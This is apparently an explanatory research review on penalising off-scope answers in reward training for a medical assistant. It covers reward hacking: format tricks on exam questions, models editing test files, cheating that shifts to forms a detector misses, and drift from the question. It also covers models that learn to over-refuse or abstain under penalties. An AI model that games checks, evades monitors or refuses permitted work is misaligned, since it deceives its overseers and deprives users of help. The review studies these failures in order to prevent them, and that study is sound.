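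Nobody seems to have seen a model learn to give such answers from a penalty. The nearest evidence comes from models given only a written instruction. Lei and colleagues found that answering one disguised off-topic question could make such a model much more willing to answer openly off-topic ones. To prevent this, the judge should read the whole conversation and compare the latest reply with the assistant's scope, however far the user's questions have moved.

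### The right subject but the wrong role

Madan's assistant isn't supposed to diagnose or prescribe, but the definition of S0 begins with diagnoses and treatments. An answer such as "That rash is eczema, so use a steroid cream twice a day" exceeds the assistant's role and still gets full marks for staying on subject. It may also score higher for helpfulness than a careful answer because it is clear and direct.

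For a routine question, the code accepts an answer that doesn't refer the user to a professional. A confident diagnosis of a mild rash could therefore pass both the referral check and the scope check. Only the safety score could block it, if the judge thought the diagnosis unsafe.

In one encouraging published example, a user reported dizziness and a racing heart. The untrained model suggested an over-the-counter painkiller, while the trained model told the user to get checked urgently and listed warning signs. But the safety rules are strict about urgent symptoms, so the example doesn't show how the trained model would respond to the rash. A separate rule stating what the assistant may do, such as "may describe common causes of a rash but may not say which one the user has", would cover both cases.

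### Format tricks in medical exam questions

Models have exploited simpler rules than these in medical training. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) worked with multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, and it earned a reward for the right answer. Models had exploited this kind of reward by stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or by putting their reasoning outside that section.

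Bin Tarek and Beheshti subtracted a penalty for each:

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early answer − 0.3 × misplaced text

To detect an early answer, software compares the reasoning section with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. To detect misplaced text, the software counts the words before the reasoning section and applies a fixed penalty if there are too many.

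Two models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 1,000 exam questions and tested on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 from a broader set of health questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with either violation.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 60 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen, broader questions | 57 | 45 | 20 |
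| Llama, same exam | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama, broader questions | 30 | 32 | 36 |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen. They roughly halved Llama's violations on the familiar exam, but its violations on the broader questions rose slightly and accuracy fell from 20 to 15 per cent. With 200 questions per test, the Llama differences could be due to chance.

These rates come from the same detectors that set the penalties, so they would miss any new way round the rules. For example, only text before the reasoning section counts as misplaced, so the model could put the same text after it. A bare answer in unusual words might also not resemble any phrase on the list.

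The correctness formula also has a gap similar to the one in Madan's table. It gives +1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. It doesn't define the main reward for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a model produces when one of these tricks works, though the two penalties may still apply.

### Rules that reduce hacking

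Adding rules can also make a learned reward harder to exploit. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, had a language model explain why one answer in a pair was better than the other, extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. During training, a judge model decided whether each answer satisfied each rule. The total reward, apart from the KL term, was

R = learned reward + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5

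so an answer that satisfied three quarters of the rules gained and lost nothing.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes through the data. At regular intervals, GPT-4o compared its answers with the starting model's. The trained model's win rate began to fall after step 52 when they used the learned reward alone, a typical sign of reward hacking, but stayed high when they added the rules. Training settings chosen to limit answer length prevented the fall just as well on this test, but the rules did about 5 percentage points better on another benchmark. Each of these comparisons used only 128 prompts.

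Much of the benefit may have come from the judge giving credit for a rule only if the answer was also concise, since learned rewards often favour long answers. On a benchmark that adjusts for length, the full method won 21.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while the learned reward alone won 15.1 per cent. Two simplified versions, which left out the concision requirement, the scaling of the rule score or both, won only 14.5 and 16.5 per cent.

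Wang and Xiong argue that a yes-or-no question is easier for a judge to get right than a fine-grained score. But when they put the same questions to the judge 100 times with some randomness in its replies, it gave its more common verdict only about 83 per cent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that rules can offset a known weakness of a learned reward, but weaker evidence that the rules resist exploitation, since the comparison didn't look for answers that followed the wording of the rules without serving their purpose.

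### When the rules are the whole reward

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such answers in training where the rubric supplied the entire reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger open model. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated what share all three reference models rejected.

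With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points under the weaker judge, so the effect wasn't limited to small models. A developer can therefore expect a better judge to reduce the problem considerably but not remove it.

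Even with the stronger judge, the answers got worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78 per cent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but nearly three times as long, and their relevance, meaning how well they stayed focused on the question, fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The model had therefore learned to drift from the question, though not necessarily out of medicine.

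Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason, though they present it as a correlation, not a proven cause. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent rewarded them for avoiding something or being correct. Training raised scores on the first kind of criterion from 28 to 43 per cent and slightly lowered scores on the second.

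Staying in scope mostly means leaving things out, so a scope penalty adds the kind of criterion that these rubrics lacked. But listing what a good medical answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go out of scope. A rule writer may therefore check for signs of good behaviour instead, such as a disclaimer or a referral to an expert, and a model can add those to any answer, including one that is out of scope.

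Two more recent papers propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines hacking as catering to the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family marks the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts, and a large gap between the two judges' scores suggests hacking. To prevent it, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Early repair is more promising for the faults in this section, because leaving out criteria can't supply one that nobody wrote.

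## Do scope penalties make models refuse too much?

A stricter rule would catch more of these answers, but it would also strengthen the incentive to refuse. A scope penalty probably causes over-refusal when the rest of the reward does too little to discourage refusing. Nobody seems to have published an over-refusal rate for a model trained with such a penalty, and the small loss of helpfulness that Madan reports, with Claude as the grader, could have other causes. The best evidence comes from safety training, where OpenAI tested a reward that penalizes wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

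### Why refusing is the cheapest way to comply

A refusal is never out of scope, so only the helpfulness score opposes it. On average, refusing earns more than answering when

helpfulness lost by refusing < chance of a flag × reward lost to a flag

The chance of a flag includes false alarms, where the detector flags a good answer.

In the earlier example, Madan's formula gave the good answer to the cough message a reward of 0.84, the blanket refusal 0.68 and a major violation −1. The good answer scores 0.16 more than the refusal, mostly because it is more helpful, but a flag would lower its reward by 1.84. So if the detector wrongly flags more than about 9 per cent of such answers, refusing everything earns a higher average reward. If a flag only set the reward to zero, the threshold would be 19 per cent.

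Even with a perfect detector, a model that can't yet separate the two halves of the message can get more reward by refusing. If one attempt in five slips into phone advice, attempting an answer gets an average reward of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for refusing.

Research on penalties for factual mistakes describes the same effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives a collapse into abstention, in which the model declines to answer, and notes that other teams had run into an "abstention trap" in practice. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which summarises this work, the collapse happens when answering every question would lose points on average, and the model stops answering even questions it can still solve.

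Penalties can also make a model overcautious without making it refuse. In *RLNVR* (2025), a project on learning from unverified real-world feedback, penalties for faults such as repetition could add up to more than the 0.1 to 0.8 points that the model typically earned. The model stopped producing original text and echoed its prompt instead. The developers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent and suggested keeping combined penalties below half the typical positive reward. Madan's penalty of −1 is far above that limit, yet Madan's model kept giving useful answers, so the limit is at most a rough guide.

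The effect of a scope penalty also depends on the starting model. To train models to give up on problems they couldn't solve, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) scored a refusal at 0 and a wrong answer at −1. The models never refused at first, so the paper had to add refusals to the training data. Most chat models already refuse some requests, so a scope penalty can usually reinforce refusals without this step.

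*Honesty Is a Race* cites safety experiments in which models trained to refuse harmful prompts also began to refuse harmless ones, especially those that affect the model's weights in a similar way to the harmful prompts. Similarly, a medical assistant trained to refuse questions about phone plans might also refuse a question about headaches from a phone screen.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports the most complete earlier test of adding explicit rules to a learned reward. The rules covered requests for dangerous or offensive content, not subject boundaries. Each training prompt had a label for the right type of response: comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with sympathy (for users who mention self-harm).

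1. Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "answers at least part of the request".
2. A judge model (the "grader") estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers tuned its instructions on 518 answers that they had labelled by hand.
3. Rules rank the possible combinations for each type of response. If the model should refuse, a short refusal without criticism ranks first and forbidden content ranks last. If it should comply, a refusal ranks low.
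4. A language model writes four answers of different quality to each training prompt, and software fits a weight to each proposition so that the total reward ranks the answers correctly.
5. During reinforcement learning, the software adds the weighted probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The total reward is

R = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

where φ_i is mostly the grader's probability for proposition i, and w_i is its weight. (A few of the φ_i are probabilities for whole classes of answer, such as "ideal".) To fit the weights, the software minimises the average of

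max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The loss is zero only when the better answer wins by at least one point. This sets the strength of the rules relative to the learned reward, so nobody has to guess the size of a penalty.

Mu and colleagues compared the result with two other models, one trained only for helpfulness and one also trained on human safety ratings. The table gives percentages from a test in which researchers on the team judged answers without knowing which model wrote them.

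| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 |

The rules achieved over half of the possible safety gain with almost no extra refusals, while the human ratings achieved all of it but left the model refusing 15 per cent of safe requests. Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a score that weights both errors equally. The rule-based model scores highest, at 97.1, but its lead over the helpfulness-only model, at 95.8, is within the noise. The rules made a clearer difference on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the helpfulness-only model answered safely 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the model trained with the rules and 99.8 per cent for the one trained with human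 ratings.

The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the test, and so got a perfect safety score. In the ratings, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, because annotators had seldom included a refusal among the poor answers to safe requests. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as real help, even though safety data made up only 1 per cent of its training data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal to every safe request.

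Further experiments fit the inequality above. Smaller graders led to more over-refusal, and the smallest judged only 44 per cent of propositions correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the largest. Weights set by hand generally caused more over-refusal than fitted weights. Dropping the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts also increased over-refusal slightly.

### Rewarding the right response

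A scope penalty scores a refusal the same way whether the user asked about a cough or a phone plan. With rule-based rewards, the model would gain points for refusing the phone question and lose them for refusing the cough question, so it could no longer avoid penalties by refusing everything.

This requires a label for every prompt, and the labels can be wrong. When Mu and colleagues' software labelled a request safe to answer, human labels matched 85 per cent of the time. Madan's software already stores a class with each question, so it could easily deduct points for refusing one about core medicine. The cough message would need another label, for requests the model should answer in part.

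Developers have tried simpler corrections as well. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes training a model to stop mentioning a topic. The basic reward was 1 if the answer contained no forbidden phrase and 0 otherwise, so a refusal could earn full marks. A second version used

R = 0.4F + 0.6NF

where F is the basic reward and N is a classifier's estimate that the answer is not a refusal. A clear refusal then earns about 0.4 and a real answer without forbidden phrases about 1. In a scope penalty, the extra term should apply only to the part of a message that the assistant ought to answer, or it would also discourage declining the phone plan.

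A reward can easily encourage a model to refuse too much, whether by accident or design. One reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, which the paper calls a systematic incentive to over-refuse. Another version removed that incentive by giving −0.2 for refusing and keeping 0.5 for answering.

OpenAI has kept explicit rules but changed what it rewards. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it moved to a reward described by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*:

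R = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn credit for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal and offering a useful alternative. A bare refusal is safe but earns little credit for helpfulness.

If scope replaces safety in this formula, the good answer to the cough message scores 0.6 and the blanket refusal scores 0.2. If a false alarm sets the reward to zero, refusing everything scores higher on average only when the detector wrongly flags more than two thirds of good answers, compared with 9 per cent in the earlier example. But the phone plan disguised as telehealth advice scores 0.64, more than the good answer, so the formula discourages over-refusal without solving disguised drift.

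Yuan and colleagues compared this reward with refusal training on otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of answers from the model trained with the reward as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers also found the reward-trained model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. This is strong evidence that a model can refuse less without becoming less safe. Medicine poses a particular risk, though, because "see a doctor" is a plausible alternative to almost any answer. If the helpfulness score rewards referrals too much, the assistant could learn to refer everyone.

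### How often do current assistants refuse wrongly?

General assistants now refuse few harmless requests on most tests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives a refusal rate of zero on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and 0.34 per cent with the consumer product's system prompt. That prompt also raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.7 to 99.5 per cent, so the extra caution led to very few unnecessary refusals.

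Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six commercial models on several of the classic public tests of over-refusal and found that the models already score almost perfectly, which leaves little over-refusal for those tests to measure. Models can still refuse too much in specialist subjects. In biology, *RefusalBench: Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier test of the same name, found that three leading models refused more than half of legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 58 per cent of the legitimate requests and 52 per cent of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not track the risk.

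Assistants restricted by a written instruction more often answer requests they should refuse than refuse requests they should answer. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of what organisations in eight industries allow and forbid. The models handled over 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13 to 40 per cent of forbidden requests written to get round the rules. Most of the larger models in Lei and colleagues' test also accepted nearly all in-scope questions. But in *Steering to Say No*, an instruction that gave models a restricted role often made them reject in-scope questions in some subjects, while carefully calibrated steering rarely did.

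These tests mostly use requests that the assistant should either answer or refuse. Mixed requests like the cough message are common in practice and much harder. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 real exchanges with one company's chatbots. More than one of the company's rules applied in 476 of them, and the chatbots got 29 per cent of those wrong, compared with 9 per cent when a single rule applied.

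They then built a test for 30 fictional companies. Each request comes with a list of what the answer must include and avoid, so refusing a permitted part and giving forbidden content both count as errors. Overall, nine models made errors on 33 per cent of requests. When asked to answer one part and leave out another, their error rates ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 46 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 21 per cent. Five of the models also answered simpler versions involving one rule at a time, and got only 2 to 4 per cent of those wrong.

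The exact rates mean little outside this test. Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose mistakes, and simpler ways of writing them produced error rates of 4 to 11 per cent on two models, compared with 32 per cent for the full method. The measured rate also depended on the judge, with five judges putting it at 33 to 70 per cent for the same answers. But the gap between single and mixed requests is large, and it also appears in the real exchanges, which human annotators labelled.

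The overall rates combine wrongful refusals with leaks of forbidden content. A developer should report the two separately for a model trained with a scope penalty, because the penalty is likely to reduce leaks and may increase wrongful refusals. If it does both, the combined rate could stay the same.

### When lost answers are worth it

An operator may reasonably accept some over-refusal. If a bank's assistant recommends an investment, a customer could lose savings and the bank could face a regulator. If it wrongly declines a question about opening hours, the customer can look them up. A stricter penalty is worth having when

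violations avoided × cost of a violation > answers lost × cost of a lost answer

Mu and colleagues' results show a realistic trade-off between unsafe answers and wrong refusals. On their human test of about 350 prompts, the model trained on human safety ratings gave roughly 10 fewer unsafe answers than the rule-based model but wrongly refused about 35 more safe requests. The table applies those numbers to four cases with invented harm scores, where 1 is a minor annoyance.

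| Case | Cost of a violation | Cost of a lost answer | Total saved | Total lost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app discusses sport | 1 | 1 | 10 | 35 | No |
| Bank assistant recommends investments | 50 | 1 | 500 | 35 | Yes |
| Clinic assistant, routine questions | 10 | 1 | 100 | 35 | Yes |
| Clinic assistant, urgent symptoms | 10 | 20 | 100 | 700 | No |

Refusing a medical question can do harm, as answering one can. Someone with chest pain who gets a polite refusal may wait too long to seek help. A clinic could therefore strictly penalise a model for giving financial advice, but also penalise it heavily for refusing any urgent medical question.

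The answer also depends on how often users ask for something outside the assistant's scope. About a fifth of the prompts in that test called for a refusal. If only 2 per cent did, the stricter model would avoid about one violation and lose about 42 answers. It would still be slightly better for the bank, but it would now be worse for the clinic on routine questions.

Anthropic accepted a wide margin when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, though it used run-time safeguards instead of a training penalty. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards sent about 8 per cent of the tasks in one broad set of tests to a weaker model, and another tester reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. That is a lot of lost answers, but a company that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon will give a violation far more weight than anything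 in the table.

Extra refusals are worth accepting only while they still prevent violations. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the safety of a small model's answers stopped improving early in training. After that, another part of the reward kept changing the model, and it refused more harmless prompts. A developer who tracks only violations would see no reason to stop such a run.

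## When does a penalty remove a behaviour, and when does the model learn to get round it?

A model can avoid a scope penalty by refusing everything, or by continuing to drift only in ways that the detector doesn't flag. Whether the penalty works, and which of these problems a developer should worry about, seems to depend mostly on the kind of drift that the detector is worst at spotting. The size of the penalty and the detector's average accuracy matter less. The best evidence comes from experiments in which models could cheat at programming tasks, so some of it may not apply to an assistant's scope.

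### Why blocking one answer may produce its neighbour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out the theoretical case for evasion in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose a system searches for the highest-scoring solution, and its developers dislike the one it finds and penalise it. The next-best solution is then likely to be a very similar one that the penalty just fails to cover, because whatever made the original score well is still there.

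In Yudkowsky's example, developers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the developers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts to research a new one. They penalise giving people drugs at all, and it plans to pay humans to give people the drugs. Each fix appears to work until the system becomes capable enough to consider more options.

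The argument needs three conditions. The system must be searching for high scores, the possible solutions must be too varied for anyone to list, and the developers must lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, a developer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess has too many positions to list, but a program can recognise a win exactly, so developers don't have to keep revising the definition of good play.

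A scope penalty meets all three conditions, though it meets the first only weakly. Unlike the AI in the story, a small model in training doesn't plan how to get round a rule. But Arbital's argument applies to any search that may find a neighbouring solution, and there are many ways to recommend a phone plan.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, replied in the comments that a system built to maximise something crude, minus a list of exceptions, "looks totally doomed" for much broader reasons, so sensible developers wouldn't build one. A scope penalty is a milder version of that design. The learned reward is less crude than "make people happy", but if it favours answering the phone question, the penalty has to counteract that preference. Yudkowsky advises listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. For a medical assistant, that would mean the list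 of permitted tasks suggested earlier.

### Can many penalties teach one rule?

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI could avoid this problem by learning what separate bans have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its developers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. From these two bans, the robot could learn not to break vases of any colour. Armstrong leaves open whether this would work in less obvious cases, such as inferring from "don't vacuum the cat" and similar bans that the robot shouldn't lock up children.

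One reader commented that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, which should favour the general ban. Another replied that this helps only if the general rule is simpler than the loophole. For scope, that depends on the training prompts. If the only off-topic prompts are about phone plans, avoiding a few words such as "tariff" is about as simple as a rule can be. If the prompts also cover mortgages, computer code and horoscopes, the model would have to avoid a long list of words, and "discuss only medicine" becomes the simpler rule. This is consistent with Yunis and colleagues' finding that varied examples of refusal help.

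This case differs from the vases because a phone tip that the detector misses also earns its full reward. The training data then contain both examples of the rule and rewarded exceptions to it, so a model that learns the rule and its exceptions fits the data better than one that learns only the general rule.

### When does drift stop paying?

A short calculation shows how much detection is enough. Suppose an in-scope answer earns 0.70, and undetected drift earns 0.85 because the judge prefers fuller help. Any flagged answer gets −1, and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of in-scope answers. If q is the chance that the detector catches drift, the average rewards are

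staying in scope: 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.615

drifting: (1 − q) × 0.85 − q × 1 = 0.85 − 1.85q

These are equal when q is about 0.13, so a detector that catches one drifting answer in seven is enough to make drifting score worse than staying in scope. But each kind of drift has its own q. If the detector catches some disguised form only 5 per cent of the time, that form scores about 0.76 on average, and training will favour it over staying in scope.

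The table compares two invented detectors. At the start of training, 90 per cent of the model's drift is open and 10 per cent is disguised.

| | Uneven detector: share caught | Average reward for drift | Even detector: share caught | Average reward for drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drift | 95% | −0.91 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Disguised drift | 5% | 0.76 | 30% | 0.30 |
| All drift at the start | 86% | | 30% | |

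With enough training, the even detector should produce the better-behaved model, even though it misses 70 per cent of drift and looks far worse in a test before training. Under the even detector, no kind of drift earns more reward than the 0.615 for staying in scope, whereas one kind still does under the uneven detector.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. If a flagged answer gets −P instead of −1, drift stops paying at

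q = (0.185 + 0.05P) / (0.85 + P)

With no penalty beyond losing the reward (P = 0), drift earns more than staying in scope if the detector flags it less than 22 per cent of the time. This threshold falls to 13 per cent at P = 1 and 7 per cent at P = 5, but it always stays above the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Drift that is flagged only as often as good answers earns 0.14 more than staying in scope at any penalty, because a heavier penalty reduces the expected reward of both equally.

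The developer may not notice either, because 5 per cent of the model's answers are flagged whether it always stays in scope or always drifts in the disguised form.

Two other changes do work in this example. Raising the detection rate for disguised drift from 5 to 15 per cent lowers its average reward to 0.57, below the reward for staying in scope. Using a judge that gives undetected drift 0.65 instead of 0.85 has the same effect, and a judge that scores scope directly might score it that low.

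The calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, not whether the model will ever sample it.

### When the check is exact

An exact detector flags every violation and nothing else, so the model can't avoid the penalty by switching to a similar form of the behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where exact detection is possible. The model gets one file with a puzzle, in which it must combine numbers to reach a target, and another with a small program that tests the solution. It returns both files and earns a reward if the test passes, so it can cheat by changing the files instead of solving the puzzle. Software can identify this with certainty by comparing the returned files with the originals.

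Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning discovered the cheating by themselves. But when Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to contain cheating, several more learned to cheat during the reinforcement learning that followed. The worst affected, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles.

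They then repeated the training of that model with this reward:

- 1 for solving the puzzle
- 1 − p for cheating
- 0 if the test fails

The penalty p was mild, at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even at 0.75, cheating gets more reward than an honest failure, and it has the higher expected reward on any puzzle the model would solve less than a quarter of the time. Cheating still fell below 20 per cent, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles honestly. Written instructions not to cheat suppressed cheating faster but did more damage, and with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

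The benefit also extended to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a judge model assessed what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. This share was 0.38 after training without a penalty and 0.15 after training with the largest one. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Cheating on these problems mostly took a form that comparing files wouldn't catch, so the results give some support to Armstrong's hope that a narrow penalty can have a broad effect. A more modest explanation is that the penalised model had learned less cheating in the first place. Before any of this training, the model's HumanEval share was 0.03, so training increased cheating even with the largest penalty.

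Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better still. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of puzzles, the best result of all. A developer training a medical assistant could similarly remove answers that drift out of scope from the example conversations before reinforcement learning starts. The developer would only have to do this once, and people could check the result.

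### The same puzzle with a partial check

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same puzzle with a detector that recognised one kind of cheating perfectly and missed two others. Their model, a Qwen with 8 billion parameters, cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers at the start. With a penalty, the kind that the detector recognised disappeared completely, so anyone relying on the detector would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. But one of the other kinds rose from 1.6 to about 26 per cent of answers. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty, as the calculation predicts for a behaviour that the detector never catches.

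The two experiments used the same task but different models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the detector's coverage is the most likely reason that one penalty suppressed cheating in general and the other only shifted it.

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector without a penalty. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged answers update both sets, but flagged answers update only one, which the developer deletes after training. The flag never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by avoiding a flag. After the deletion, every kind of cheating was close to zero, including the kinds the detector couldn't detect, and the share of puzzles the model solved was 16 percentage points higher than before training.

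This is promising, but the method also needs a related training task that offers no chance to cheat. For a medical assistant, that might be a set of purely medical questions. Nobody seems to have tried the method on scope.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Most detectors do not rely on an exact check. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks with flawed rewards: programming, answering patients' questions and writing biographies. They repeated each set-up ten times with the training data in a different order, so their results depend much less on luck than most in this field.

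In the programming task, training penalised the model whenever a detector flagged an answer. One detector was a large judge model, and the other was a probe that read the trained model's internal states. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models can learn during training to get round an imperfect detector, even one that looked accurate beforehand.

To test whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a fixed share of them at random. Before training, the judge was right about 86 per cent of the time and the probe about 76 per cent. Simulated detectors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to learn, much as with the even detector in the table above.

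They explain the results with a calculation like the one for scope. A passing program earns 3 points, code that runs earns 0.5, and a flagged program loses 3. With a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time, hacking earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and triggers a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, so it earns 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25 on average.

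The same sum shows that if the detector is poor, hacking can earn more than an honest attempt even when the detector's errors are random. At 70 per cent accuracy, hacking earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. On these assumptions, accuracy has to be above about 83 per cent before an honest attempt earns more. Randomness only stops the detector from getting worse as the model changes.

Penalties could be too weak or too strong. Penalties at half the normal weight, or from detectors that rarely fired, didn't stop the hacking, because it remained worthwhile even when the model was occasionally caught. At twice the normal weight, with the penalty graded by the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into useless answers. In those runs the penalty was about as large as the reward for a correct program, so avoiding flags mattered more than solving the problem. Overall, only 12 of 670 training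 runs collapsed this way.

Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This failed in four out of ten runs, even with perfect labels. The labels covered only successful hacks, so failed attempts, and correct programs that included an unnecessary attempt, stayed in the training data and reinforced the habit of trying to hack. A scope detector that flags only finished advice could leave a similar gap. For example, an assistant that ends its cough advice with "Shall I compare some phone plans for you?" hasn't given phone advice, but training on that answer encourages the habit of offering it.

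### Better detectors

The patient questions are the closest of the three tasks to scope. Each question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient. This reward gives some credit for pleasing the user, as does a judge that rewards phone advice because the user asked for it. Training without a detector made the model agree with wrong suggestions more often.

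A penalty based on the original probe didn't help, and one based on the original judge helped only somewhat. Wong and colleagues then made the detectors more sensitive, used easier questions, and either switched to a more capable judge or dropped answers the probe flagged. Wrongful agreement fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The model's medical accuracy fell by about 1 point with the probe and not at all with the judge.

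In tests, the more sensitive probe caught 75 per cent of wrongful agreement, up from 18, but it also flagged 48 per cent of acceptable answers. If the software only drops flagged answers, these false alarms waste training data. If it penalises those answers, it strongly encourages the model to refuse.

A detector's score on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it will work during training. More capable judges performed better during training, although all the judges had scored similarly beforehand. In the biography task, where models earned higher rewards for more detail and began to invent facts, the probe caught 68 per cent of bad answers in testing but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training. The improved probe reduced hacking only slightly, while the improved judge suppressed it fully.

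An approximate detector can do much better than this. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote programs. A strong penalty based on these classifiers cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The model could still write honest, correct solutions, and the classifiers stayed accurate as the model changed.

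The training data probably explains the difference. The probes that failed in the study by Wong and colleagues were trained on unrelated examples of deception, whereas Jiang and colleagues used about 133,000 labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of hacking from their own programming task, it suppressed hacking too.

Jiang and colleagues also labelled every attempt to cheat, whether or not it worked. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating were poor at spotting attempts. Given an attempt to cheat and an honest answer to the same problem, they gave the attempt the higher score between 13 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. Training them on all attempts raised this to at least 96 per cent.

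### Penalties that change during training

Developers can also add rules as new behaviours appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for mental-health counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores from the reward model. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every answer against the current list:

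R = learned reward − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The software removes a penalty once no answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with separate benchmarks. In the counselling benchmark, one model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The writing benchmark is scored from 0 to 100.

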